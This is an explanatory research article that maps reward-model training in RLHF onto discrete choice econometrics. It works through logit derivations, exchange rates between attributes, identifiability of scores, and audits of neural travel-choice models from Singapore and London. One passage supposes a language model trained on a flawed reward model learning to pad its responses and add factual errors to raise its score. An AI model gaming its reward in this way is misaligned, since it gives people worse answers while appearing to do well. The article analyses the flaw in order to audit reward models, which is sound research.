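# Testing Learned Reward Models for Coherent Tradeoffs with the Methods of Discrete Choice Econometrics

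## Reward models and travel choice models share one formula

A reward model is a neural network that scores how good a response to a prompt is with a single number. AI developers train it on comparisons in which people picked the better of two responses. They then use its scores to train a language model to give responses that people would pick, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Discrete choice econometrics is the branch of economics that models choices among a few separate options, such as a commuter's choice between car and bus. Its standard formula, the logit, is also the usual formula for training reward models.

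Economists have spent half a century developing ways to check a fitted logit model, such as testing whether it implies a plausible monetary value for an hour of travel, or whether it ever predicts that a higher fare will make more people take the bus. Transport researchers have since applied these checks to neural networks, including some that predict travel choices in Singapore. No published study appears to have run all of these checks on a trained reward model. The existing evidence comes from separate work on travel-choice networks, reward models, and language models that developers use to judge text.

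### From comparisons to a score

People find it hard to grade text on an absolute scale. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a rater may not know whether a response deserves a 7.3 or an 8.1 but may be confident about which of two responses is more accurate or safer. So developers collect comparisons between pairs of responses. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student asking how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests apologising politely and proposing a new deadline. The other tells the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it. A labeller marks the first as better, which gives one data point. The labeller is usually a person, though *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes that a carefully prompted language model often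 does the labelling instead.

The network is typically a language model with a new final layer. Where the original produced probabilities for the next word, the new layer produces a single number at the end of the response. Training links two such numbers to a choice through the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) is the score of response A. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95.

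Suppose the polite reply to the professor scores 2 and the rude one scores 1. The formula then gives the labeller's actual choice, the polite reply, a probability of 0.73, and the training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, 0.31. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27, the loss would be 1.31, and the correction to the score gap would be almost three times as strong. Repeating these corrections over thousands of pairs amounts to a logistic regression on score differences. Because the loss depends only on those differences, adding ten points to every score would not change how well the model fits, and a single score does not measure quality in absolute terms.

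The finished reward model can score responses that no person has ever judged, and this is what makes it useful. The language model writes responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original language model. Zeng and colleagues give the exact optimum of this compromise:

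new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

The number β sets the weight of the penalty. With β at 0.1, a lead of 0.6 points multiplies a response's odds against its rival by e⁶, or about 400. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, varied β in real training runs and found that the language model's behaviour levelled off at about half the shift the formula implies. Small leads in score can still cause large changes in what the language model writes.

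### From random utility to the logit

Economists derived the same formula from a theory of how people choose. In a random utility model, each option gives the chooser a utility U = V + ε. The systematic part, V, depends on factors the analyst can observe, such as the fare and the travel time. The random part, ε, covers everything else, such as the weather that morning, a dislike of crowds, or a lapse of attention. The chooser takes the option with the highest U. Because the analyst observes V but not ε, they can predict only the probability of each choice, which depends on the distribution of ε.

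The logit follows if each ε is an independent draw from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians also use for the largest of many random quantities. Heckman (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Models*, works through the derivation, which is short. The chooser takes A over B when

ε(B) < ε(A) + V(A) − V(B)

Hold ε(A) at some value e. A standard Gumbel variable falls below a number c with probability exp(−exp(−c)), so B loses with probability exp(−exp(−(e + V(A) − V(B)))). Now average this over all values of e, weighting each by the Gumbel density, exp(−e) × exp(−exp(−e)). The substitution t = exp(−e) turns the average into the integral, from zero to infinity, of exp(−t × (1 + exp(−(V(A) − V(B))))). That integral is

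P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V(A) − V(B))))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with V in place of r. The same argument works for more than two options. A is chosen when its utility exceeds the largest utility among the other options, and the largest of several independent Gumbel variables is also a Gumbel variable. The probability of choosing A is then exp(V(A)) divided by the sum of exp(V) over all the options.

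If the noise is normally distributed instead of Gumbel, the model is a probit, as Koyejo notes in *Human Preference Models*. These lectures also equate the economist's "utility" with the machine learner's "reward". *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes standard reward-model training as maximum likelihood under a random utility model, and Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the reward-model formula a binary logit. Zeng and colleagues treat the prompt as the situation the chooser faces and the possible responses as the options.

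Discrete choice models in economics go back to the psychologists Thurstone and Luce. McFadden (1972) brought their ideas into economics in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, and he received the Nobel prize in 2000 for his theory of discrete choice.

The two fields differ in what goes into V. A transport economist usually writes V as a weighted sum of a few measured quantities and can read the weights off the fitted model. A reward model computes r from raw text through billions of parameters. No single parameter is the weight on factual errors, so researchers have to infer any tradeoffs from the scores the model gives.

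### What one attribute is worth in another

An attribute is a property of an option that can vary while the rest stays fixed. Take a commuter whose utility falls by 0.10 for every dollar a trip costs and by 0.045 for every minute it lasts:

V = −0.10 × dollars − 0.045 × minutes

The marginal rate of substitution (MRS) between two attributes is the amount of one that offsets a one-unit change in the other, leaving V unchanged. Here a minute is worth 0.045 / 0.10 = 0.45 dollars, so an hour is worth 27 dollars. Transport economists call this the value of time.

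Suppose the car costs 6 dollars and takes 20 minutes, and the bus costs 2 dollars and takes 40. Then V is −1.5 for the car and −2.0 for the bus, and the logit formula gives the car a 0.62 probability of being chosen. The value of time gives the same difference in V. The bus saves 4 dollars but takes 20 more minutes, which are worth 9 dollars, so it is 5 dollars worse, or 0.5 units of utility.

An elasticity is the percentage change in a choice probability when an attribute rises by one percent. In this model it equals the coefficient times the attribute's level times the probability of choosing something else. For the car's cost that is −0.10 × 6 × 0.38, or about −0.23, so a one percent rise in the cost of driving cuts the probability of driving by about 0.23 percent. Unlike the value of time, the elasticity depends on the starting point, and it would be larger in magnitude if driving cost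 12 dollars instead of 6.

Monotonicity, the simplest of these ideas, requires the score or choice probability to move in the expected direction whenever an attribute gets better or worse. For example, raising the price of parking should never make driving more likely. In a weighted sum, the negative weight on dollars guarantees this, but a neural network can violate it unless its designers build in the constraint.

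All three carry over to text. Imagine a reward model with only two attributes:

score = −1.2 × factual errors + 0.3 × length in hundreds of words

One more error lowers the score by 1.2 points and each extra hundred words raises it by 0.3, so the model's MRS between errors and length is 400 words per error. A response with one error and 600 extra words therefore scores 0.6 points higher than a correct response. In the earlier calculation with β at 0.1, the same lead multiplied a response's odds by about 400. A language model trained to the optimum on this score would learn to pad its responses and make errors.

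The example is invented, and real reward models are less tidy. Wang and colleagues measured the "price" of a feature, their term for the average drop in score when the feature is deleted and all other text is kept. Across 18,537 responses, deleting headers and bold type lowered the score by 0.174 standard deviations, and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.028. Deleting both lowered it by 0.485, more than twice the sum. The effect of one kind of formatting depended heavily on whether the other was present, which a weighted sum cannot express.

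They also tested whether a language model responds to these tradeoff rates. They retrained copies of the reward model with some rates raised or lowered. Before training any language models on these copies, they forecast how the models' use of headers, lists and length would shift. The forecast based on the full change in scores got the direction right in all 20 cases where the direction was consistent across starting models, and it explained 82 percent of the change. A forecast based only on the measured rates explained 50 percent. The rates therefore do affect behaviour, but a short list of them misses much of the change, especially in length.

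### What held-out accuracy leaves out

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) observes that developers mostly judge a reward model by its accuracy, which is the share of test pairs it ranks correctly. Accuracy on held-out pairs, which are not used in training, can be high even when the model's exchange rate between errors and length is badly off, because accuracy depends only on which response scored higher and not on the size of the difference.

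A second invented model gives only 0.1 points per hundred words, so it takes 1,200 more words to offset an error. The table shows how much higher each of the two models scores a first response than a second.

| First response compared with the second | Lead at 400 words per error | Lead at 1,200 words per error | Same ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One error fewer, same length | +1.2 | +1.2 | Yes |
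| Same errors, 200 words longer | +0.6 | +0.2 | Yes |
| One error fewer, 200 words longer | +1.8 | +1.4 | Yes |
| One error more, 200 words longer | −0.6 | −1.0 | Yes |
| One error more, 600 words longer | +0.6 | −0.6 | No |

When one response has one more error than the other, the models disagree only if it is also between 400 and 1,200 words longer. If the models disagree on 3 of every 100 test pairs, their accuracies can differ by at most 3 percentage points, and by less if the labellers are split on those pairs. There may be almost no such pairs if longer responses in the test set tend to have fewer errors. But a language model in training can produce many of these longer responses with extra errors if they increase its reward.

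The two models give different probabilities to the second row of the table, 0.65 and 0.55. With enough pairs, a calibration check could tell them apart by testing whether events given a probability of 0.65 happen 65 percent of the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking calibration and downstream behaviour alongside accuracy for similar reasons.

Accuracy is still useful for predicting how well a reward model will work in training. Wang and colleagues cite Frick and colleagues (2025), who compared several measures of reward models and found that accuracy on human preferences best predicted the outcome of RLHF. How well accuracy predicts the outcome depends heavily on the test pairs. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on prompts from the training run itself was a much better predictor of which reward model would train the better language model than accuracy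 on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark. Neither result concerns any particular exchange rate.

A well-known travel forecast was accurate even though parts of the model behind it were wrong. In the early 1970s, McFadden's team forecast ridership on BART, the San Francisco area's new rail system, before it opened. He recalled in Access Magazine that the official forecast for BART's share of work trips was about 15 percent, his team's was 6.3 percent, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2 percent. But the model had overestimated both bus use and people's willingness to walk to a station. McFadden concluded that the team had been right partly for the wrong reasons. A planner who used the same model to choose between more stations and more feeder buses could have made the wrong choice.

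### Four tests of coherence

"Coherent" is a loose word, and here it means only that a model passes one of four tests, which should always be named.

- Stable MRS. The exchange rate between two attributes stays roughly the same across prompts and wordings that give no reason for it to change.
- Monotonicity. The score never rises when an attribute gets worse and everything else stays fixed. This needs an agreed direction, which factual errors have and length often does not.
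- Stable elasticities. The same percentage change in an attribute produces about the same response after someone retrains the model or rewords the text.
- Agreement with a single scale. One number per response can account for all the pairwise judgments. A judge that puts A over B, B over C and C over A fails. A reward model cannot produce such a cycle, since it scores each response separately, but a pairwise judge, which compares two responses directly, can.

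A model can pass one test and fail another, and passing all four shows only that its tradeoffs are orderly. The invented model passes, with an exchange rate of 400 words per error everywhere and a lower score for every added error. Yet in its scoring, a page of padding would make up for a wrong drug dose. Training labels don't guarantee better tradeoffs either, since people make these judgments under instructions and time pressure. A labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and a reward model trained on such labels could give confident wording a perfectly consistent weight.

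## What comparison data can and cannot pin down

A reward model's score has no natural zero or unit, so some numbers an auditor could compute from it depend on arbitrary features of the training. The exchange rate between two attributes is safer to use. We can see why by varying the invented score from the previous section, −1.2 per factual error and +0.3 per hundred words, and checking which quantities change.

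### Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt

Labellers nearly always compare two responses to the same prompt. As Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*, one can therefore add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing the fit. Suppose a model scores two answers about a drug dose at 3 and 1, and two poems at 0.5 and 0. Subtracting 10 from both medical scores puts both poems above both medical answers but leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so the comparisons cannot show which set of scores is better.

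Eisenstein and colleagues had this problem when they combined several reward models, for example by taking the median score. If each model has its own constants, the median mixes numbers with different baselines. They added a small penalty to the training loss that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero. This puts the models on a common baseline, but it also centres both a pair of excellent answers and a pair of terrible ones on zero. For similar reasons, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against reading a single score as the probability that a response is correct. A rule such as "block anything that scores below zero" needs a separate calibration step.

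The constant is harmless in RLHF because it raises or lowers the scores of all responses to a prompt equally, so it cancels when their probabilities are made to sum to one. It also drops out of the MRS, which depends only on how the score changes as the response changes. An auditor can therefore compare a rate of 400 words per error on medical prompts with a rate of 900 on history prompts, as the stable-MRS test requires, even though the scores are not comparable.

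### Doubling every score

Doubling the invented score changes its weights to −2.4 per error and +0.6 per hundred words. One error still offsets 400 more words (2.4 / 0.6 = 4 hundred), and every ranking stays the same. But when two responses are equally long and one has one fewer error, the probability of preferring it rises from 0.77 to 0.92.

In a random utility model, the scale of the score reflects how large the systematic part of utility is compared with the noise. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, write the noise level explicitly as b:

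P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V(A) − V(B)) / b))

Doubling both V and b leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so analysts set b to 1, and the fitted weights then shrink as noise grows. If two groups of labellers have identical tradeoffs but one works in a hurry and chooses with twice as much noise, the model fitted to the hurried group will have weights half as large, at −0.6 per error and +0.15 per hundred words. Both models imply the same tradeoff of 400 words per error, but someone who compared only the weights on errors would wrongly conclude that the hurried labellers care half as much about facts.

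Elasticities do depend on the scale. When a 600-word response competes with a 400-word response that has the same number of errors, making the longer response one percent longer raises its chance of winning by 0.64 percent under the original score and by 0.83 percent under the doubled score. To choose between the two scales, an auditor has to find the multiplier that best predicts held-out human comparisons. Without such data, an elasticity reflects whatever scale the model happens to have.

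In RLHF, doubling the score has the same effect as halving β, the weight of the drift penalty. A developer who adjusts β to allow a fixed amount of drift will get the same language model from the original score or the doubled one.

### Applying any increasing curve

Let f be any smooth, strictly increasing function, and replace the score r with f(r). By the chain rule, the effect of an error on the new score is f′(r) × 1.2, and the effect of a hundred words is f′(r) × 0.3. The factor f′(r) cancels from the ratio of the two effects, which is still 4.

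The same result follows without calculus. A correct 400-word response and an 800-word response with one error both score 1.2. Applying f changes both scores to f(1.2), so the responses stay tied. Ties like this define the exchange rate, so any change that preserves the ranking also preserves the exchange rate.

Auditors can easily misapply this result because they usually measure whole steps. They divide the fall in score from adding an error by the rise from adding a hundred words, which gives the wrong answer if f is curved. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) recommends such a curve, the logarithm of the probability that a response beats a reference response. If an auditor transforms the invented score this way, with the correct 400-word response as the reference, adding an error lowers the new score by 0.770 and adding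 a hundred words raises it by 0.139, which suggests 555 words per error. If the auditor instead lengthens the faulty response until its score matches the original's, the answer is again 400 words per error.

The curve must also act on the total score. Developers often train separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness and add the scores. Transforming each score before adding them changes the tradeoff, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues intended. In their example, one response beats the reference with probability 0.9 on both properties, and another does so with probability 0.45 on one and 0.99 on the other. Both have the same total raw score. The transformation multiplies the balanced response's odds against the lopsided one by about 1.8. For the lopsided response, a small increase in the raw score on the weak property now raises the total 55 times as much as an equal increase on the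 strong one.

The table covers all three changes. The constant can differ between prompts, while the multiplier and the curve are the same for every prompt. The elasticity refers to the logit choice probability.

| Quantity | Add a constant for each prompt | Multiply by a positive number | Apply an increasing curve to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking within a prompt | Survives | Survives | Survives |
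| Score difference within a prompt | Survives | Changes | Changes |
| MRS | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Elasticity | Survives | Changes | Changes |
| Comparison of scores across prompts | Changes | Survives | Survives |

Monotonicity also survives all three.

### When the right order is enough

Some uses of a reward model need only the ranking. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model for this purpose needs only "order consistency", meaning it puts any two responses in the same order as the true utility. Their theory assumes that labellers are more likely to pick the better response when the gap in quality is larger. This holds for both the logit and the probit, so the theory doesn't require the logistic formula.

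They tested the idea by training an ordinary classifier to predict, from one response alone, whether that response won its comparison, and they used the classifier's output as the score. In more than 12,000 runs with six language models, they used the learned scores to select the best of 500 responses, with existing reward models simulating the labellers and evaluating the chosen responses. The classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry models, though Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10 percent of the labels were wrong. A score can thus be good for choosing responses without having a logistic scale, and an auditor who put the classifier's score into the usual elasticity formula would get a number with no clear meaning.

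A perfect ranking would give the right marginal rate of substitution (MRS) because it would contain all the ties. A nearly perfect ranking might still give the wrong MRS, since a model could have high accuracy whether its MRS was 400 or 1,200 words per error.

RLHF uses the gaps between reward scores as well as their order. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues consider two responses that beat a reference 99 and 99.9 percent of the time. With a penalty weight of 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second against the first by 10, although people would barely notice the difference. Training on their transformed score multiplies the odds by only 1.01. But flattening the scores too much can slow training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that this happens when a reward model gives similar scores to most of what the language model writes, even if the reward model is accurate.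 Two reward models with identical rankings and exchange rates can therefore produce different language models.

Replacing each score with its percentile among the original language model's responses to the same prompt removes the dependence on the curve. *InfAlign* (2024) proves that this percentile stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the scores. Percentiles can be compared across prompts, but they only measure how good a response is relative to what that language model usually produces for the prompt.

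### When nobody knows the link

A link function converts a gap in scores into a choice probability. Reward-model training normally assumes that the link is logistic, and this assumption gives the size of a gap its meaning. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what an analyst could learn from unlimited comparisons between sequences of actions. The analyst can learn more from a labeller whose mistakes follow a known logistic curve than from one who never makes mistakes, because error-free choices reveal only the order of the sequences, while the rate of mistakes also reveals the size of the gaps. For example, if the labeller chooses A over B 73 percent of the time, A's score is one point higher.

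Real data are much sparser. In a typical reward-model dataset, each response appears in just one comparison, so the network has to estimate choice frequencies from similar texts. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of different language models. The Arena data they cite had more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. They prove that the reward network's score gaps approach the true ones as the data grow, if the noise is logistic. Their error bound has p(1 − p) in the denominator, where p is roughly the choice probability. An error of a given size in the probability therefore distorts the score gap about 25 times as much at 0.99 as at 0.5, which is another reason to measure exchange rates near ties.

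Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, drops the logistic assumption and requires only that the same increasing link apply to every pair. The approach comes from econometric work on binary choice in the 1970s and 1980s. Even with an unknown link, comparison data can rule out a nonlinear transformation of the scores, as an example with three responses shows. Suppose A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0. The two gaps are equal, so people choose A over B as often as they choose B over C. If r is replaced with exp(r), the gaps become 4.7 and 1.7, and no strictly increasing link can give both the same frequency. Kallus proves that when the data contain a rich enough range of gaps, they determine the scores up to a positive multiplier and a constant for each prompt.

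So an auditor who doesn't know the link can still report the MRS and the ratio of one score gap to another. To report an elasticity, the auditor also needs to estimate the link, which could be done by plotting how often people chose the higher-scoring response at each gap size.

Even a common link may be too much to assume, since long technical answers, for example, may be harder to judge than short ones. Kallus also discusses a model in which the noise varies from pair to pair but a tie still splits choices evenly. For a model as flexible as a neural network, the data then generally determine only which response is better, not by how much. The exchange rate can still be recovered by finding the extra length at which people split fifty-fifty between the longer response with an error and the shorter one without.

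Despite these results, a poorly fitted model can still give the wrong MRS. For example, a score learned with the wrong link may not be an increasing function of the true one. Kallus simulated choices from a blend of two logistic curves shifted in opposite directions. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons using the logistic formula but no separate reward model, did worse as the shift grew. A method that estimated the link from the data did better. A small experiment with a language model of 0.6 billion parameters showed a similar but noisier pattern. Both experiments measured the reward that the trained models earned, not the MRS. *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) also works without a known link, in tasks that involve a sequence of decisions.

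### Tradeoffs across prompts

Developers also have to decide how much an improvement on one prompt matters compared with an improvement on another. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) imagine two language models. The first fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and the second improves the style on two other prompts. The second wins two of the three comparisons, but the first is far better if the medical fix is worth 100 and each style improvement is worth 0.2. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm given only which response won on each prompt can always find the language model the developer would prefer.

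The logistic formula gives every improvement a size, but that size reflects how reliably people choose the better response, which may not match how much better it is. Nearly everyone will choose a text without an obvious spelling mistake over the same text with one, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice, so the formula can give the two improvements similar sizes. Within one prompt, labellers can show which error is worse by comparing a response that has the spelling mistake with one that has the medical error. They rarely make such comparisons between responses to different prompts.

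Whitfill and Slocum instead asked labellers how much they would pay for an improvement, though no money changed hands, and collected judgments on more than 25,000 pairs of responses. The amounts clustered more tightly around the centre than a logistic distribution would, which they take as evidence against Bradley–Terry. This evidence is weak because Bradley–Terry restricts the noise in judging a given pair, not how much the difference in value varies from pair to pair. They also found that a model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56 percent less squared error than one trained on choices. We should expect some advantage, since only the first model had seen any amounts.

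Directly comparing responses to different prompts would determine the prompt constants. Sun and colleagues tried this and got better reward models, especially when the responses to each prompt were too alike to tell apart. However, their labellers were simulated and already scored every response on a single scale. A human labeller would have to decide whether a good poem is better than a good answer about a drug dose.

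## How transport economists audit a neural choice model

In principle, people's choices reveal how much of one attribute they would give up for another. But a neural network trained on a few thousand choices may get these tradeoffs wrong. Transport researchers have looked for such errors in networks that predict how people travel.

Choice modellers have long distrusted good fit on its own. In 1973, Moshe Ben-Akiva, one of the first researchers in the field, wrote that a model could reproduce its data perfectly and still be useless for prediction if its assumptions about behaviour were wrong. Brathwaite, Vij and Walker (2017), who quote him in *Machine Learning Meets Microeconomics*, explain that he meant predicting what people will do after a policy change, such as a new city toll.

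Wang, Wang and Zhao (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis*, showed how to check a neural network the way economists check a logit. Their networks were tiny compared with language models. Each took 25 numbers as input, such as the cost of driving, the driving time and the traveller's income, rather than text.

### Reading utilities and slopes from a network

A network that predicts choices among five travel modes computes five numbers in its last layer, one per mode. The softmax function turns them into probabilities using the logit formula for more than two options, so an economist can treat the numbers as the systematic utilities, V, of a random utility model with Gumbel noise. A plain logit is then a network with no hidden layers.

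As with a reward model, no single parameter of the network gives the weight on cost, so Wang, Wang and Zhao work with the function that turns inputs into probabilities. They get some quantities directly from the probabilities and utilities, and the rest from slopes, which measure how fast a probability changes as one input changes. In the table, P(k) is the probability that one person chooses mode k, x is any input, and α is the utility the person gains from one more dollar.

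| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Choice probability | P(k) = exp(V(k)) / sum of exp(V) over all modes |
| Predicted choice | The mode with the highest P |
| Market share of mode k | Average of P(k) over all people |
| Substitution between modes k and m | P(k) / P(m), tracked as an input changes |
| Social welfare | Sum over people of (1/α) × log(sum of exp(V) over all modes), plus a constant |
| Probability derivative | ∂P(k)/∂x |
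| Elasticity | ∂P(k)/∂x × x / P(k) |
| MRS between inputs x and y | (∂P(k)/∂x) / (∂P(k)/∂y) |
| Value of time | The MRS with time as x and cost as y |

The original formula for the MRS has a minus sign in front, which gives the slope of the tradeoff, but the values of time in the paper are positive, as they are here. The logarithm in the welfare formula is, up to a constant, the utility a person can expect from the best available mode. Dividing it by α converts it into dollars.

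For the commuter from the first section, these formulas give the familiar answers. She drives with probability 0.62. In a logit, the slope of that probability is P × (1 − P) times the weight on the input, so another dollar lowers the probability by 0.0235 and another minute lowers it by 0.0106. The ratio of the slopes is again 27 dollars an hour, because P × (1 − P) cancels.

The cancellation can fail in the Singapore networks, because every input feeds into every utility. Raising the cost of driving can change the number that the network computes for walking. The slope then becomes

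∂P(k)/∂x = P(k) × (∂V(k)/∂x − average of ∂V/∂x over all modes, weighted by P)

The ratio of two such slopes can still be interpreted as the extra cost that would offset one minute saved and leave the probability of driving unchanged. This may differ from the extra cost that would leave the utility of driving unchanged. We cannot tell from the utilities which figure is right, because adding the same amount to all five changes no probability. Salvadé and Hillel (2025), in *Functional effects models*, warn that the output of such an unrestricted network is usually inconsistent with random utility theory.

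### The Singapore experiment

The data came from a July 2017 survey in which 2,073 people in Singapore each considered seven hypothetical trips. The researchers kept 8,418 choices with a complete set of five modes: walking, public transport, ride hailing, driving and riding in an autonomous vehicle. They used 5,050 for training, 1,684 for choosing among network designs and 1,684 for the final analysis.

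They first trained 100 networks with randomly drawn hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before training. These included the number of layers (1 to 10), the number of units per layer (25 to 200) and the strength of the penalties on large weights. The most accurate design had five hidden layers. They then trained that design another 100 times with the same settings and data, so only chance in training, such as the random starting weights, could make the results differ. They used a plain logit for comparison.

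The five-layer networks predicted choices 5 to 8 percentage points more accurately than the logit, on average. They also came closer to the real market shares. In the test data, people chose to drive 44.5 percent of the time. The five-layer networks predicted 46.9 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points across the 100 runs, while the logit predicted 68.6 percent.

The logit's 24-point error is suspiciously large. A logit with a constant for each mode, trained by maximum likelihood, reproduces the shares in its training data exactly, so it should also come close to the shares in a random test sample. The error suggests that the benchmark was weak, and the accuracy gap probably overstates the networks' advantage.

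The two kinds of model gave similar welfare gains for a simulated one-dollar cut in the cost of driving, about $520 in the networks and $491 in the logit. However, the researchers had to average each person's α over the 100 runs to get a sensible figure from the networks, because α could take unreasonable values in single runs.

### Similar accuracy, different demand curves

A demand curve shows how the probability of driving changes with the cost of driving. The researchers drew one for each run, holding the other 24 inputs at their sample means. Three of the runs had accuracies of 60.2, 59.5 and 58.6 percent, so the best predicted only about 27 more of the 1,684 test choices correctly than the worst, yet the three curves looked nothing alike.

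In the run with 60.2 percent accuracy, the probability of driving dropped from 96.6 percent to 7.8 percent as the cost rose from 7 to 9 dollars. A logit would need a weight of about −2.9 per dollar to produce that drop, 29 times the commuter's weight. In the run with 58.6 percent accuracy, the probability of driving increased with cost above 25 dollars, a range that few people in the training data had faced.

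The paper puts the steepest slope of the first curve at about 6.5 percentage points per dollar. That cannot be right in these units, because the curve falls 88.8 points over two dollars, so its slope must reach at least 44 points per dollar somewhere in that range. The network may have received rescaled costs. An auditor can catch this kind of error by changing the input by a small, known amount and checking whether the probability changes by about as much as the computed slope implies.

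Averaged over the 100 runs and the sample, each mode's elasticity with respect to its own cost and travel time was negative, as it should be. A one percent rise in the cost of driving reduced the probability of driving by an average of 1.9 percent, but the standard deviation across runs was 5.0. If the values were normally distributed, about a third of the runs would have the wrong sign. The elasticity of public transport use with respect to its cost averaged −4.3, with a standard deviation of 9.6. Because every run used the same data, these standard deviations measure how much the estimates vary with the randomness in training, and are not ordinary standard errors.

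In one run, the median value of time was 26.8 dollars an hour among people in the training data and 27.8 among those in the test data. Wang, Wang and Zhao compare this with earlier studies, which found values from 7.8 to 30.3 dollars an hour for various modes, and with a review that put the value of time between 21 and 254 percent of the hourly wage, or 5.7 to 70 dollars at the average US wage in 2018. A range that wide makes the test lenient, and the wage comes from a country other than the one studied. In the same run, a sizeable share of people had negative values of time, which implies that they would pay to make a trip longer. The values also varied enormously from run to run, and some of those were negative too.

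The value of time is the effect of travel time divided by the effect of price, so a small error in the price effect can change it greatly. Suppose two networks both predict that one extra minute lowers the probability of driving by 0.010. The first predicts that one extra dollar lowers it by 0.001, which gives a value of time of 600 dollars an hour. The second predicts that one extra dollar raises it by 0.001, which gives −600. The two networks would still make almost identical predictions about any small change in price.

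### Three causes of unreliable estimates

Wang, Wang and Zhao attribute these failures to three causes.

**Sensitivity to hyperparameters.** In the first 100 networks, which had randomly drawn settings, some demand curves were completely flat. The predicted share for driving averaged 80.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points. A network that is too simple cannot represent people's behaviour, and one that is too flexible fits noise. The researchers put the VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility, at about 320,000 for a network with eight layers of 100 units and at 25 for the logit. Searching for good settings helps a lot, but the search selects for accuracy, and the three runs described above all came from the winning design.

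**Non-identification.** A logit's training loss has a single lowest point, so every training run ends there. A network's loss has many low points, and the random start determines which one a run reaches. Many of them give nearly the same accuracy, so accuracy can't be used to choose between them. Two runs of the Singapore network can therefore give different values for the MRS. This makes the problem more serious for an auditor than the arbitrary constants and multipliers of the previous section, which do not change the MRS.

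**Local irregularity** can arise because training minimises the average error over the whole dataset. A sharp drop in the curve between 7 and 9 dollars adds little to that average if few people faced such prices or if most of them chose as the network predicted, and an upturn above 25 dollars adds almost nothing if hardly anyone faced those prices. The researchers link this to adversarial examples, in which a tiny change to an image makes a network misclassify it with great confidence. The irregularity distorts slopes more than probabilities, since a curve can stay close to the true one and still wobble.

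The causes need different remedies. More data above 25 dollars would probably straighten the upturn, but a better search over network designs would not.

### How far averaging helps

The paper's main practical advice is to average the demand curves from all 100 runs. The average curve is smoother than the individual ones, and it falls most steeply between 5 and 20 dollars, which is plausible. Where one run's curve drops sharply at 8 dollars and another's at 12, the average slopes gently.

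Averaging removes only errors that differ from run to run. The average curve still rises slightly at costs above 25 dollars. Above 20 dollars, the averaged networks also predict that people will use public transport less as driving gets more expensive, although the two are substitutes. Similarly, in the table of elasticities, a one percent rise in ride-hailing fares reduces the probability of walking by 2.4 percent, when it should increase it. The standard deviation across runs is 7.6, so the standard error of an average over 100 runs is about 0.76, and chance differences in starting weights are unlikely to explain the result. Most likely, many of the runs share the same error.

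Averaging over people can also hide errors. The median of 27 dollars looks reasonable only because the negative values lie on one side of it and the very large ones on the other. A planner who wants to know what a faster bus is worth to poorer passengers needs those passengers' values, and the errors may not cancel within a small group.

An average of 100 networks is also a different model from any one of them. Someone who trains and uses only one network gets a single curve, which may be the one with the cliff.

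### What later work has changed

In the version they published in 2020, Wang, Wang and Zhao added records of real trips in London and attributed more of the problem to small samples. They concluded that larger samples, averaging and better regularisation all make the economic quantities significantly more reliable. A companion paper with the same main title, *Deep neural networks for choice analysis*, found that networks beat logits in both prediction and interpretation when there are about ten thousand observations or more, many inputs, or a complex process behind the choices, and did worse in the opposite conditions. The Singapore training set has 5,050 choices, about half that number of observations.

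A later London study makes it hard to believe that sample size is the full explanation. *Alternative Graph Neural Networks* (Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used 81,086 trips and trained its models on those made by about 80 percent of the households. The team included the Singapore study's lead author. One of their networks, ASU-DNN, computes the utility of each mode from that mode's own attributes and the traveller's characteristics. It predicted 73.1 percent of test choices correctly, against 71.3 percent for the logit. The team also checked, for each test trip, whether extra time and extra cost both lowered the utility of driving. Both did so for every trip in the logit, but for only 13.8 percent of trips in ASU-DNN. ASU-DNN's figure for public transport was 78.8 percent.

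Among the 13.8 percent of trips that passed, the median value of driving time was 28.56 pounds an hour, which looks plausible next to the logit's 39.68. A reader who saw only that median would not know that the network had failed on about six trips out of seven. These results come from one trained network, and the data may partly explain the failures. Half of the trips would have cost 57 pence or less to drive, and time and cost both grow with distance, so the effect of cost may be hard to learn separately from that of time.

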